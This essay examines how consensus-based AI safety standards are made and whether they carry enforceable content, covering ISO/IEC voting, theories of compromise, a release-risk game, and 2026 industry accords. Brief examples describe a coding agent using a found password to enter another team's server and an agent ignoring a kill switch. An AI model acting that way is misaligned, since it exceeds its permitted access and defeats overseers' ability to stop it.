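# Legitimacy and Content of Consensus-Based AI Safety Standards

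## What consensus-based AI safety standards are

A standard is a published set of requirements or methods meant for repeated use by people who did not write it. AI safety standards cover matters such as how a company tests a model before release, who inside the company signs off on the results, and what it tells customers about known flaws. They are consensus-based when the people drafting them settle the text by general agreement instead of taking it from a single authority. The drafters are usually a mix of AI companies, regulators, academics and campaign groups.

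The two best-known standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved after reaching consensus and that provides rules or guidelines "for common and repeated use". *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, adopts this definition for a study based on 50 interviews with standards experts.

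Lawyers use the word "standard" in almost the opposite sense from people who write technical standards, as Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously*. In legal writing, "do not drive unreasonably fast" is a standard, and a limit of 60 miles an hour is a rule. People who write technical standards aim for something like the speed limit.

### Why AI law depends on standards

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. That word is too vague for an engineer to implement, so someone has to decide whether it means encrypting the model's files, having two people approve every access, or withstanding attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

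Legislators seldom decide such things themselves. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, cites a count in which more than 99 percent of major American laws from 1947 to 2016 gave meaningful responsibility to government agencies. AI standards extend this delegation to committees outside government. Schiff thinks lawmakers delegate for understandable reasons, since they lack time and expertise and the technology is moving quickly. But he also notes that this shifts power from people who answer to voters to technical bodies that are fairly opaque and sometimes captured by industry.

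The committees write process-based and outcome-based standards, and often mix the two. A process-based standard prescribes steps, such as carrying out an impact assessment or recording where the training data came from. Auditors can easily check these steps, but a company can also complete them without making anything safer. An outcome-based standard sets a level of performance and lets companies choose how to reach it, which encourages invention but is harder to audit and easier to game. Existing AI standards on robustness and bias lean towards outcomes, but Schiff finds that they often don't set a numerical level.

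### Four routes to an agreed text

The oldest route is the formal standards committee. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for AI, SC 42, which has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Its work includes ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems.

A regulator can also convene the drafting, which usually produces a code of practice, a detailed text that companies may follow to show that they meet a law's general duties. The current example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Governments sometimes commission standards from formal committees too. European committees are writing "harmonised standards" for the AI Act, and a company that follows one will be legally presumed to comply.

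Companies can set up their own standards body. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body, to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves.

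Finally, states and companies sign joint declarations, such as the Paris Call. These are usually much shorter than a committee's standard and leave more of the details for others to work out.

### How a committee reaches consensus

Of these routes, the formal committee has a written test for whether its members agree, set out in the Directives, the rulebook for technical work published by ISO/IEC (2026). Consensus there means "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also try to consider what everyone with a stake in the standard thinks, and to resolve the disagreements between them. Under a note to the definition, consensus "need not imply unanimity".

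For half of this test, the chair checks whether anyone is still objecting. A member who has no opinion or has stopped coming to meetings does not block consensus.

The members of an ISO or IEC committee are national standards organisations, one per country. Members with full duties and voting rights are called P-members, for "participating". A project begins when two thirds of the P-members who vote accept a proposal and enough of them (four in a small committee, five in a larger one) promise to send experts. A member that votes no must give a reason, or its vote does not count.

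The experts then form a working group and write a draft. Working groups decide by consensus, without voting (ISO, 2020). Their text goes to the whole committee as a "committee draft", normally for eight weeks of comment. The committee has to respond to every comment, and if two P-members object to how the secretariat proposes to proceed, they can force a meeting. New drafts follow until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus, or until the committee shelves the project. A committee may skip the committee draft stage, though it should not if that would endanger agreement.

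If one country's delegation objects at a minuted meeting that a testing requirement is far too weak, and maintains that objection, the committee's leadership first decides whether it counts as "sustained opposition". That depends on whether an important part of some affected interest supports the objection, and the leadership also decides, case by case, which interests are affected. If the objection doesn't qualify, the leadership records it and work continues. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but need not succeed. The objectors have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they can't veto the draft. If the chair is still in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can decide whether the draft moves forward.

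After that, national bodies decide by vote rather than discussion. They all receive the text as an "enquiry draft" and have twelve weeks to vote. It passes if two thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee then makes technical changes, the revised text normally goes through a final six-week vote with the same thresholds. Otherwise, ISO and IEC publish the text.

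Abstentions don't count as votes, so they can greatly reduce the support a draft needs to pass. If all 45 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, a draft could pass with 34 votes for and 11 against. If 25 of them abstained, 15 votes for and 5 against would be enough. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that members from the Global South often abstain because they have few people to follow the work.

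A vote against also has to come with technical comments, or it does not count. This rule makes sense for a plug or a shipping container. It suits AI safety less well, because an objector may think that the engineering is sound but the accepted level of risk is intolerable, and she still has to express that objection in technical terms.

### Consensus, compromise, votes and acquiescence

The ISO/IEC test is a procedural one that a chair uses to decide when to move on. Philosophers who write about consensus are interested instead in what people think of something after they have agreed to it.

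The political philosopher Daniel Weinstock distinguishes consensus from compromise by how the parties rank the agreed position against their own. They reach consensus when every party has come to regard the agreed position as better than the one it started with. In a compromise, each party still prefers its own position on the issue itself but has reason, all things considered, to accept the agreed one as better than no agreement.

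Walker and Lovat (2022), in *The Moral Authority of Consensus*, quote these definitions but do not adopt them. Writing about decisions at the hospital bedside, they define consensus as any general agreement reached through unforced argument about what is best for the group. Participants may have made concessions, provided that nobody went beyond what their own values allow. Most of what Weinstock calls compromise is therefore consensus to them. They reserve the word "compromise" for outcomes that people vote through, trade for a favour elsewhere, or accept because time is short.

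They also distinguish consensus from unanimity, majority voting and acquiescence. Unanimity means that everyone agrees, in private as well as in public. A majority vote requires no argument. Acquiescence means going along without being persuaded, because of pressure, fatigue, deference or the lack of a better option.

The dispute is partly over labels, but the choice of definitions matters. Weinstock's distinguish standards that signatories believe in from those they merely put up with, which is useful to know, while Walker and Lovat's show whether anybody argued. For standards, it seems best to define consensus as general agreement, unanimous or not, reached by answering objections, and to use Weinstock's definition of compromise.

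A published standard shows little of the negotiation behind it. In a hypothetical case, a committee of seven publishes one clause: "Developers shall give outside testers six weeks with a model before release." When the talks opened, two frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) wanted two weeks, a consumer group wanted twelve, and the other four members wanted something in between.

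Perhaps a government testing institute brought its records, which showed serious flaws appearing in the fourth and fifth weeks and almost none later, and the developers and the consumer group both changed their minds. That is consensus by any definition. It is also unanimity if nobody kept a private doubt, but not if one developer still had a doubt and stopped pressing it after hearing an answer.

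Or perhaps there were no records and nobody changed their mind. The developers still think two weeks is plenty and the consumer group still wants twelve, but all of them would rather have six than nothing. Weinstock would call this compromise. Walker and Lovat might call it consensus if the parties had really argued the question first, but not if the developers accepted six weeks in exchange for deleting a clause on whistleblowers.

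If the chair calls a vote and wins it five to two, the committee has made a majority decision rather than reached a consensus. Acquiescence is also different from consensus. For example, the consumer group's only delegate, who can spare a few hours a week, might give up at the tenth meeting because the developers' staff have an answer for everything and she has no time to check any of their answers.

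All seven members signed in every version, and a chair could have recorded consensus in each under rules like those of ISO and IEC. (Five votes out of seven meets the two-thirds fallback.) Raus, Mortier and Eeckloo (2018) argue more generally, in *In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks*, that compromise differs from consensus in process, not outcome. The different histories begin to affect decisions when someone must apply the clause to a case the committee did not foresee. For example, a developer might retrain part of an old model and ask whether the six weeks start again. The committee with the records can base its answer on how long flaws take to surface, while the committee that split the difference has only the six-week figure to go on.

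### Where a standard's authority comes from

Most of the people a standard affects took no part in writing it, whatever form the consensus took. How far they should obey or defer to it is a question of legitimacy, a word with two meanings that are easily confused. In one sense, a standard or its makers are legitimate if they are entitled to have others obey or defer to them. In the other, they are legitimate if people believe they have that right. Polls can measure this belief but can't establish the right itself, since the public may trust a body that has done nothing to deserve it or may never have heard of one that has.

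Mueller and Yoo use "legitimacy" in the opinion sense. They distinguish "internal" legitimacy, as judged by participants and likely adopters, from "external" legitimacy, as judged by society at large. They consider the external kind at least as important for AI because technical choices contain value choices. Whoever writes a benchmark for bias has to decide how much risk of discrimination is acceptable, and societies disagree about that. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees observed that a fairness standard built on an American rule of thumb for hiring would be illegal to deploy in Britain. Mueller and Yoo conclude that leaving such choices to a narrow group with no outside check will not last politically. This prediction about stability is probably right, but it does not settle whether the narrow group was entitled to choose, which would be a fair question even if nobody complained.

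Claims to legitimacy in the stronger sense usually draw on three sources, which political scientists call input, throughput and output. A standard can claim input legitimacy when the people it affects had a say in it, directly or through a representative. Throughput legitimacy depends on how the process ran, and the right to be heard, the duty to answer comments and the possibility of appeal all count in ISO and IEC's favour. Output legitimacy depends on how good the results are, so a testing standard that catches dangerous models has some legitimacy whoever wrote it.

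Committees often face trade-offs, such as between wide participation and speed. Roberts and Ziosi heard that efforts to widen participation had slowed the work, because newcomers who were unable to attend regularly would reopen nearly settled points. Formal openness also doesn't ensure that everyone can participate equally. One interviewee contrasted experts whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours. A committee with this imbalance can follow its procedure exactly and still have a weak claim to have included the people it affects.

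### The case for consensus standards

Mueller and Yoo know most of these complaints and defend private consensus standards anyway. An ideal regime for AI would be democratically accountable, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce. They think no institution can be all of these, because accountability slows things down and the people who understand the technology best tend to have interests of their own. Rejecting standards for falling short of the ideal is what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy. They argue that the fair comparison is with the regulation governments actually produce, and that standards are better than this regulation, making them the "second-best" choice.

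One argument for consensus-based standards is that AI changes quickly. European officials spent more than a year designing the AI Act around single-purpose systems, then had to rework the draft when ChatGPT appeared. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was reportedly matching advanced Western models with far less computing power. Mueller and Yoo expect that the engineers who make such advances are less likely than lawmakers to be surprised by them.

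Government agencies would also struggle to get the necessary expertise. New AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year in industry, which few agencies could match. Each use of AI also requires specific knowledge, so a few generalists in government would not be enough.

Companies that helped write a standard are more likely to follow it in earnest. Rival standards can also compete for adoption, as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth once did for home networks. A court may treat compliance with a standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care. Companies in different countries can also follow the same standard, whereas a statute usually applies only in the jurisdiction that passed it.

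The argument that standards can be developed quickly is weaker for formal committees than for standards in general. Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and even the fast-track procedures are slow compared with the pace of AI development. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards bodies have many of the same delays as government, largely because the procedures that cause the delays also protect the bodies' legitimacy. A small company-run body could move faster, but it would do so by consulting fewer people.

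Expertise presents a similar difficulty because it helps only if the experts take part. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, as largely absent from the formal committees. Experts who do take part can use their knowledge to steer the text towards their own interests. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge this danger and hope to contain it through better rules, such as requiring consensus within each class of participant. Without such a rule, they calculate, a committee in which civil society holds 15 percent of the seats could in theory declare consensus while most of that 15 percent objected. They also criticize ISO and IEC for offering independent experts and campaign groups no formal way to take part directly, and for charging 199 Swiss francs for a copy of ISO/IEC 42001.

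Railway companies will agree on a common gauge unprompted because they need one, but safety standards mostly protect other people, and a company can ignore them and still sell its product. Roberts and Ziosi found low uptake of international AI standards for roughly this reason. Mueller and Yoo reply that companies will adopt demanding standards to keep governments from doing something worse. That may be right, but it means private standards work best where a government could plausibly regulate. Mueller and Yoo also mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation, and a code that a regulator convenes and companies help write fits neither category.

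Still, critics have to name something better that a government could build in time, which is harder than listing the faults of committees. A more troubling doubt is that people who disagree deeply will agree only on things that are abstract or vague. Raus and colleagues report this worry in writing about hospitals with different moral outlooks, and they cite a comparison of the ethics codes of more than 500 companies that found substantial overlap and some identical codes. A committee can avoid vagueness by insisting on a definite requirement and outlasting or outvoting those who object, but then it has less to offer anyone who asks why they should follow the standard.

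## What makes an agreed standard able to guide a decision

A standard can guide a decision when it has principled content, meaning requirements that rule out some courses of action for stated reasons that also settle new cases. Most texts meet this definition only partly. Four questions help judge how far a given text meets it.

1. Does it rule out anything that one of the parties would otherwise do?
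2. Would two outsiders, working separately, apply it to a new case in the same way?
3. Does it give reasons that settle cases nobody foresaw?
4. Does it hold when keeping to it costs its authors something?

The six-week testing clause from the hypothetical committee of seven does well on some of these. It forces the two developers to change their plans, and two outsiders would nearly always agree on whether a company had complied. But the clause doesn't include a reason for the six weeks, so it can't settle the case of the retrained model. Nobody will know whether a developer will comply under pressure until one has a finished model, a rival is about to launch, and the testers still want another month.

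A standard can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A rule that every model must have a name is clear, but it wouldn't change what companies do, because none planned to release a model without one. Two outsiders could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same model under the rule "Do not release unsafe models," even though it seems to rule out a great deal. Whether a standard holds when following it becomes expensive depends on how companies behave as well as on what they wrote. Drafters can improve the odds by naming someone to look for breaches and specifying what happens after one.

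### How consensus could thin a standard out

The argument that consensus strips a standard of content has four premises. The parties want to do different things, and some of their plans are riskier than others. Each party can block the text, either by objecting until the others give up or by refusing to sign. Each will block any rule that forbids something it means to do. All of them would rather publish some text than none. If all four premises are true, the parties will publish a text that forbids only what none of them intended to do.

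An invented example makes this easier to see. Five firms are negotiating a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe at which a company may release a model. Left to themselves, they would release at an estimated risk of up to 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 percent. (Nobody can estimate such risks this exactly, but the logic doesn't depend on it.)

Suppose each firm blocks only rules that would upset its own plan. The 5 percent firm then blocks every ceiling below 5 percent, and no firm blocks 5 percent. The firms agree on 5 percent, and none of them changes its plan.

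The stricter firms, however, may refuse to endorse a high ceiling. A 5 percent ceiling, for example, would lend legitimacy to risks that the firm with a 0.1 percent limit finds appalling. If every firm rejects any ceiling above or below its own limit, the five cannot agree on a number, because any number will differ from the limits of at least four of them. They can still all promise to release only models whose risk is "acceptable", since each will interpret the word as its own limit. The EU's code for general-purpose AI similarly leaves each company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

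Other decision rules produce different ceilings. In a majority vote, 1 percent would win, because the three most lenient firms would prefer it to any lower figure and the three strictest would prefer it to any higher one. If firms voted only against ceilings that disrupted their plans, 2 percent would win by four to one, which is enough to pass an enquiry vote at ISO and IEC.

| How the firms decide | Lowest ceiling that passes | Firms that must change their plans |
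|---|---|---|
| Each can block a ceiling below its own limit | 5 percent | None |
| Each can also block a ceiling above its own limit | None, only a word | None |
| ISO/IEC voting thresholds | 2 percent | One |
| Simple majority | 1 percent | Two |
| The strictest firm dictates | 0.1 percent | Four |

Consensus does worst here if the aim is to change what companies do, but the other methods also have problems. The 1 percent ceiling passes only because three firms outvote two, and the losing firms have heard no reason to accept it. The 0.1 percent ceiling depends on one firm's power over the rest. The example also doesn't show that these firms should choose the number at all, rather than the public who would bear the risk.

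### When firms accept a tighter rule

The weakest premise is that each party will block any rule that forbids what it plans to do. This treats plans as fixed, but some rest on beliefs that other people can correct. The 5 percent firm may have set its limit so high because it thought it could recall a bad model within a day. If the others show that nobody can recall a stolen copy, the firm has a reason to lower its limit. Argument can also lead to less caution, since the 0.1 percent firm might learn that it had exaggerated a danger and raise its limit.

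A firm may also accept a tighter rule without changing its mind about the risk, if its rivals have to follow the rule too. Suppose the 2 percent firm and the 5 percent firm each have a finished model with an estimated risk of 2 percent, and six more months of testing would reduce it to 1 percent. If both release now, each earns $10 billion. If both wait, each earns $9 billion. If only one waits, it earns $5 billion and the other earns $12 billion.

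Each firm would also lose $200 billion in a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. A release with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe therefore costs each firm $4 billion on average, and one with a 1 percent risk costs each $2 billion. Subtracting the expected losses from both models from a firm's earnings gives the following results, in billions of dollars.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
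|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | 2 | 6 |
| Firm waits | −1 | 5 |

Each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release and each ends up with $2 billion. A binding 1 percent ceiling on both would give each $5 billion, so they should vote for it even though neither would follow it alone. The ceiling doesn't require the three stricter firms to change their plans, so all five can agree on it unless those three hold out for something lower. Consensus then produces the same number as the majority vote, and two firms change their plans.

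The result depends on the agreement actually binding the firms. A firm that can't check whether its rival is really waiting has good reason to release first. A company outside the agreement can also undermine it by releasing at once and taking the customers, which puts the firms inside back in something like the situation in the left-hand column.

Some evidence suggests that real companies think along these lines. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, although both have often clashed with him. This evidence is weak because endorsing a slowdown requires no sacrifice until somebody has to slow down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the AI industry, called the fears behind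 the proposal a "distraction".

### Whether the parties must agree on reasons

The firms could also agree on a practical measure, such as six weeks of outside testing, without settling the number they have argued about so far. They could agree even if their reasons differ. The 0.1 percent firm might back the measure to prevent a catastrophe and the 5 percent firm to avoid lawsuits.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called arrangements like this "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. He argued that judges and legislators often agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on why, and that a divided society could hardly run a legal system otherwise. For example, people can support the same law to protect endangered species because they believe that humans have duties to nature, want stable ecosystems, or hope that some obscure species will yield a medicine.

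Sunstein also described people who agree on an abstract principle but not on what it implies. They may all think murder is wrong and still disagree about abortion. The five firms agree in this way when they settle on "acceptable". His work suggests that negotiators who are stuck should try to be more specific, though they are usually tempted to be more abstract.

Raus and colleagues show a weakness of agreeing only on the measure. They imagine two hospitals, one that offers euthanasia and one that opposes it. The hospitals agree that patients who request euthanasia will transfer to the one that offers it. This solves the practical problem, but the opposing hospital may still feel complicit in the deaths, because the two never settled whether euthanasia is wrong. Raus and colleagues also warn that when partners deal with conflicts only as they come up, the most powerful partner may control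 which ones come up.

The philosopher John Rawls wanted a deeper kind of agreement than a truce. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he used the term *modus vivendi* for the truce between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. They tolerated each other because neither side could win, and either side would have stopped once it became strong enough. In an "overlapping consensus", people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice for reasons found in their own outlooks. They would keep to those principles even if their own side came to dominate.

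Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a democracy, and a testing rule among rival companies is a much smaller matter. Companies also tend to be moved by interests rather than the moral convictions he attributed to citizens. But his distinction still helps in judging whether companies will keep to a standard when it puts them at a disadvantage. If a developer accepts six weeks of testing while it is level with its rival, then drops the rule as soon as it falls behind, the two companies had only a truce. Many standards probably start that way. Rawls thought a truce could deepen as people came to value the rules they lived under, and Raus and colleagues suggest something similar about hospitals that work side by side.

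The two views also deal with new cases differently. A company might sell a model that keeps learning after release, so that the version customers use in June is not the one outsiders tested in January. The six-week clause covers only the time before release. Someone following Sunstein would compare this case with ones already settled. If the committee had earlier ruled that a heavily retrained model needs fresh testing, a model that retrains itself probably does too. Someone following Rawls would return to a principle that all parties share, perhaps that companies shouldn't expose the public to serious flaws that a test would have caught, and work out a testing schedule from it.

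Comparing cases works well in courts, which decide many of them and publish their reasoning. A standards committee may revise its text only every few years. The text therefore needs to include some reasons, but they needn't be very deep. "Six weeks, because serious flaws often appear in the fourth and fifth" would be enough to deal with the model that keeps learning, and people can accept it whatever they think about the ethics of risk. A standard for plugs can do without such explanations because plugs change slowly, but AI developers constantly produce cases that nobody foresaw.

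### Three agreements from late 2026

AI companies took part in three prominent agreements in the last months of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The Accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

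Each company promises four layers of control, as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. First, it will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and will make sure that they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team will check that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too. Fourth, an independent board committee will receive the reports and see that any problems get fixed.

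The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed in November. The Canadian technology site BetaKit lists six governments among its backers, including those of Canada and France, and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The broadcaster Global News also lists Japan. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut their systems down when things go wrong. The signatories also plan a public repository of information from risk assessments, in a standard format so that readers can compare models. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

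In September, King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential discussions to develop the Dumfries House Principles, and the King hosted their launch at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is to set out human values and limits by which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI must serve human beings and the environment". Each heading is followed by more specific "practical implications".

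### What the agreements rule out

The Accord commits the six companies to having an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, which may well require some of them to do something new. Its promises about internal controls probably change less, because AI developers already test their own models and publish safety assessments, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

But the Accord sets no limit on risk, and it doesn't require a company to hold back a model when an auditor finds a fault. The board committee must make sure the fault is fixed, but the four layers don't require this to happen before release. All five firms in the invented example could comply with the Accord and keep releasing models at risks from 0.1 to 5 percent.

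The Paris Call's promise to shut systems down goes further, at least on paper, because a company loses money every hour a popular model is offline. The promise to allow "some" independent testing rules out refusing all of it, but a company that gave testers a single afternoon could claim to have kept that promise.

Of the three, the Dumfries House Principles may contain the most definite prohibition. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, must remain human decisions, and a ceremonial sign-off is not enough. That would forbid an insurer from letting software reject claims for cancer treatment on its own. The companies that helped draft the principles mostly don't make such decisions themselves, which makes the limit easier for them to agree to. It mainly restricts the armies, courts, hospitals and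 insurers that buy their products.

The principles are more tentative about dangers closer to the companies' own work. Freedom Bunker reports that red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself unaided and attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. These are the right subjects, but the principles leave governments to draw the lines, and governments have yet to agree on them.

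### How outsiders would apply them

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to finish a coding task as fast as possible. The agent finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to log into another team's server. The Accord requires the company to ensure that its models don't access technical systems in "unintended ways". One auditor might find a breach, because nobody intended the agent to use that server. Another might find none, because the company had deliberately given the agent access to the folder and everything in it. Both readings are reasonable, and the Accord doesn't help the auditors choose between them.

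More detailed rules could narrow the gap, but the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard notes. Each company picks its own auditor, who needs no government licence. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as a strength because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing and lets companies adapt as the technology changes. Those are real advantages, especially while nobody knows the best way to audit a frontier model, but the arrangement sacrifices consistency. Six companies could hire six auditors who each interpret "robust internal controls" differently, and a company that disliked its auditor's interpretation could hire another.

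Outsiders would find the Dumfries rule on human decisions easy to apply in extreme cases. If software rejects a patient's treatment and sends the letter automatically, no human has decided anything. In a less clear case, a doctor might spend seven and a half hours a day approving 300 rejections, looking at each for 90 seconds. Two outsiders could disagree about whether she is making the decisions or only signing off on the software's. A minimum time per case, or a record of how often she overrules the software, would help them agree.

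The planned repository could do the same for the Paris Call. Companies can now describe a model's dangers in whatever terms they like. If they all had to answer the same questions in the same format, outsiders could at least compare the answers. How useful those answers are will depend largely on who designs the form, since companies will have a chance to argue for leaving out questions they dislike.

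### Whether their reasons reach new cases

The Accord's main reason for its four layers is that they will give companies, customers and the public confidence that the technology is "operating as intended". That assurance helps with a model that escapes its developer's control, but not when the developer's intentions are the problem. For example, if a company knowingly releases a model with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and its controls measured that risk correctly, everything has operated as intended.

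The Paris Call's signatories reason that frontier models cross borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. This reasoning can settle some cases the drafters may not have considered. Suppose an American company that signed the call finds that one of its models has broken into a power company's network in Brazil, which has not endorsed the call. The reasoning applies to Brazil as much as to countries that have endorsed the call, so the company should warn Brazil too.

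The Dumfries House Principles are more useful here than either of the others. One of their headings requires human accountability "where stakes are ultimate". Few people would deny that the stakes are ultimate for a family when authorities decide to take a child away from her parents, so the principle extends naturally to that decision, even though it is not on Freedom Bunker's list of decisions that must stay human. The authorities can then use the rule against ceremonial sign-offs to work out what sort of human involvement they need.

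The principles are less helpful when they conflict. They describe AI as "an essential engine of human progress" and also recommend prudence at the frontier. A company with a model that could speed up cancer research but carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe could cite the first in favour of release and the second against it, because the principles don't explain how to weigh progress against prudence. A line on liability quoted in The National has a similar gap. It says developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but it isn't clear what the responsibility should be proportionate to.

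### Deadlines, auditors and the cost of compliance

None of the three agreements had faced a serious test by early December 2026. Companies sometimes hold back against their own interests. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI paused testing in September after an agent failed to respond to a "kill switch". That was before the Accord existed, so if companies show restraint in future, it will be hard to tell whether the agreements caused it.

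It is also unclear who has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Freedom Bunker reports that the companies agreed to the principles but none formally signed them. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement fits Freedom Bunker's account better, since it describes the companies' representatives as participants who contributed to the text. A company that later ignored the principles could say it had only taken part in a discussion.

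It is clear who endorsed the Paris Call, but not how it would be enforced. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he has no objection to its content. But he expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up, because earlier voluntary standards failed without regulators' support. If he is right, better drafting alone wouldn't make it effective.

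The Accord has gained the most since publication. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies to discuss carrying it out, and the White House then announced deadlines, according to the broadcaster CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance by the same day, which is a weaker promise.

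These dates add real content. The original Accord set no deadline for hiring an auditor, so a company could have put it off for years and said that it was still looking. From 1 January, a journalist can ask Meta who its auditor is, and outsiders will agree on whether it has one. The dates may also make enforcement more realistic. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, might punish companies that break public promises. The agency would find it far easier to prove that a company had no auditor than that its controls were not "robust". But the threat of punishment also gives companies a reason to keep their next promises vague.

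So far, though, the dates cover only whether teams, auditors and standards exist, not how demanding they are. The minimum internal standards could matter most, because any minimum rules something out. That depends on whether the companies adopt a common minimum or each write their own, and on whether outsiders can read it.

Auditors could also add content to the standard, much as courts give meaning to "reasonable care". The first auditor to find that a company's controls were not robust would have to say what was missing, and the next auditor could build on that finding. An auditor who had to decide about the agent with the borrowed password would help settle what "unintended" means for everyone. Sunstein's judges manage without an agreed theory in this way, but they publish their judgments and read one another's. Under the Accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.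 Unless the companies release those reports or share them at the regular meetings they have promised to hold, each auditor will have to interpret the text from scratch.

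## How negotiation shaped the EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a better test than the agreements of late 2026 of whether content survives negotiation, because its drafters published three drafts before the final text. They also explained in the second draft what they had changed and why. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

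The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable ones. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the category currently covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047.

### Who drafted the code

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, ran the process. It appointed 13 independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups. Three of the chairs (Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake) and six of the vice-chairs wrote the safety and security chapter. One of those vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi, also co-wrote the interview study of standards experts cited earlier. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*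 (2025), the AI Office chose the experts partly for their independence, including having no financial interests.

National members vote on an ISO standard, but participants in the EU process only commented, and the chairs decided what to change. The chairs wrote that they were seeking "broad agreement" on the code's structure and principles, but they had no formal test of agreement like the one in the ISO/IEC Directives.

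A public consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. On 30 September the AI Office held an opening meeting with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first draft appeared on 14 November. Participants had two weeks to rate and comment on each measure through the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), and sent 354 responses. The drafters published a second draft in December and a third in March 2025. They missed the AI Act's 2 May deadline and published the final text on 10 July.

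AI companies had an extra chance to influence the text because the chairs held separate workshops for model providers, including one on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society groups and academics may "support the process".

There is a practical case for such workshops, because companies have to carry out the measures and are unlikely to describe their security arrangements in front of 1,000 people. But in April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that large AI companies had privileged access to the drafters. The chairs had earlier promised to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible", and they pointed to the surveys and working group meetings that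 were open to others. Those channels only partly answer the complaint, because a campaigner who fills in a survey can't hear what a company told the chairs in a workshop and so can't rebut it.

### Discrimination and the list of systemic risks

The second draft named five risks that every company had to treat as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) dropped discrimination from the final chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* and kept the other four.

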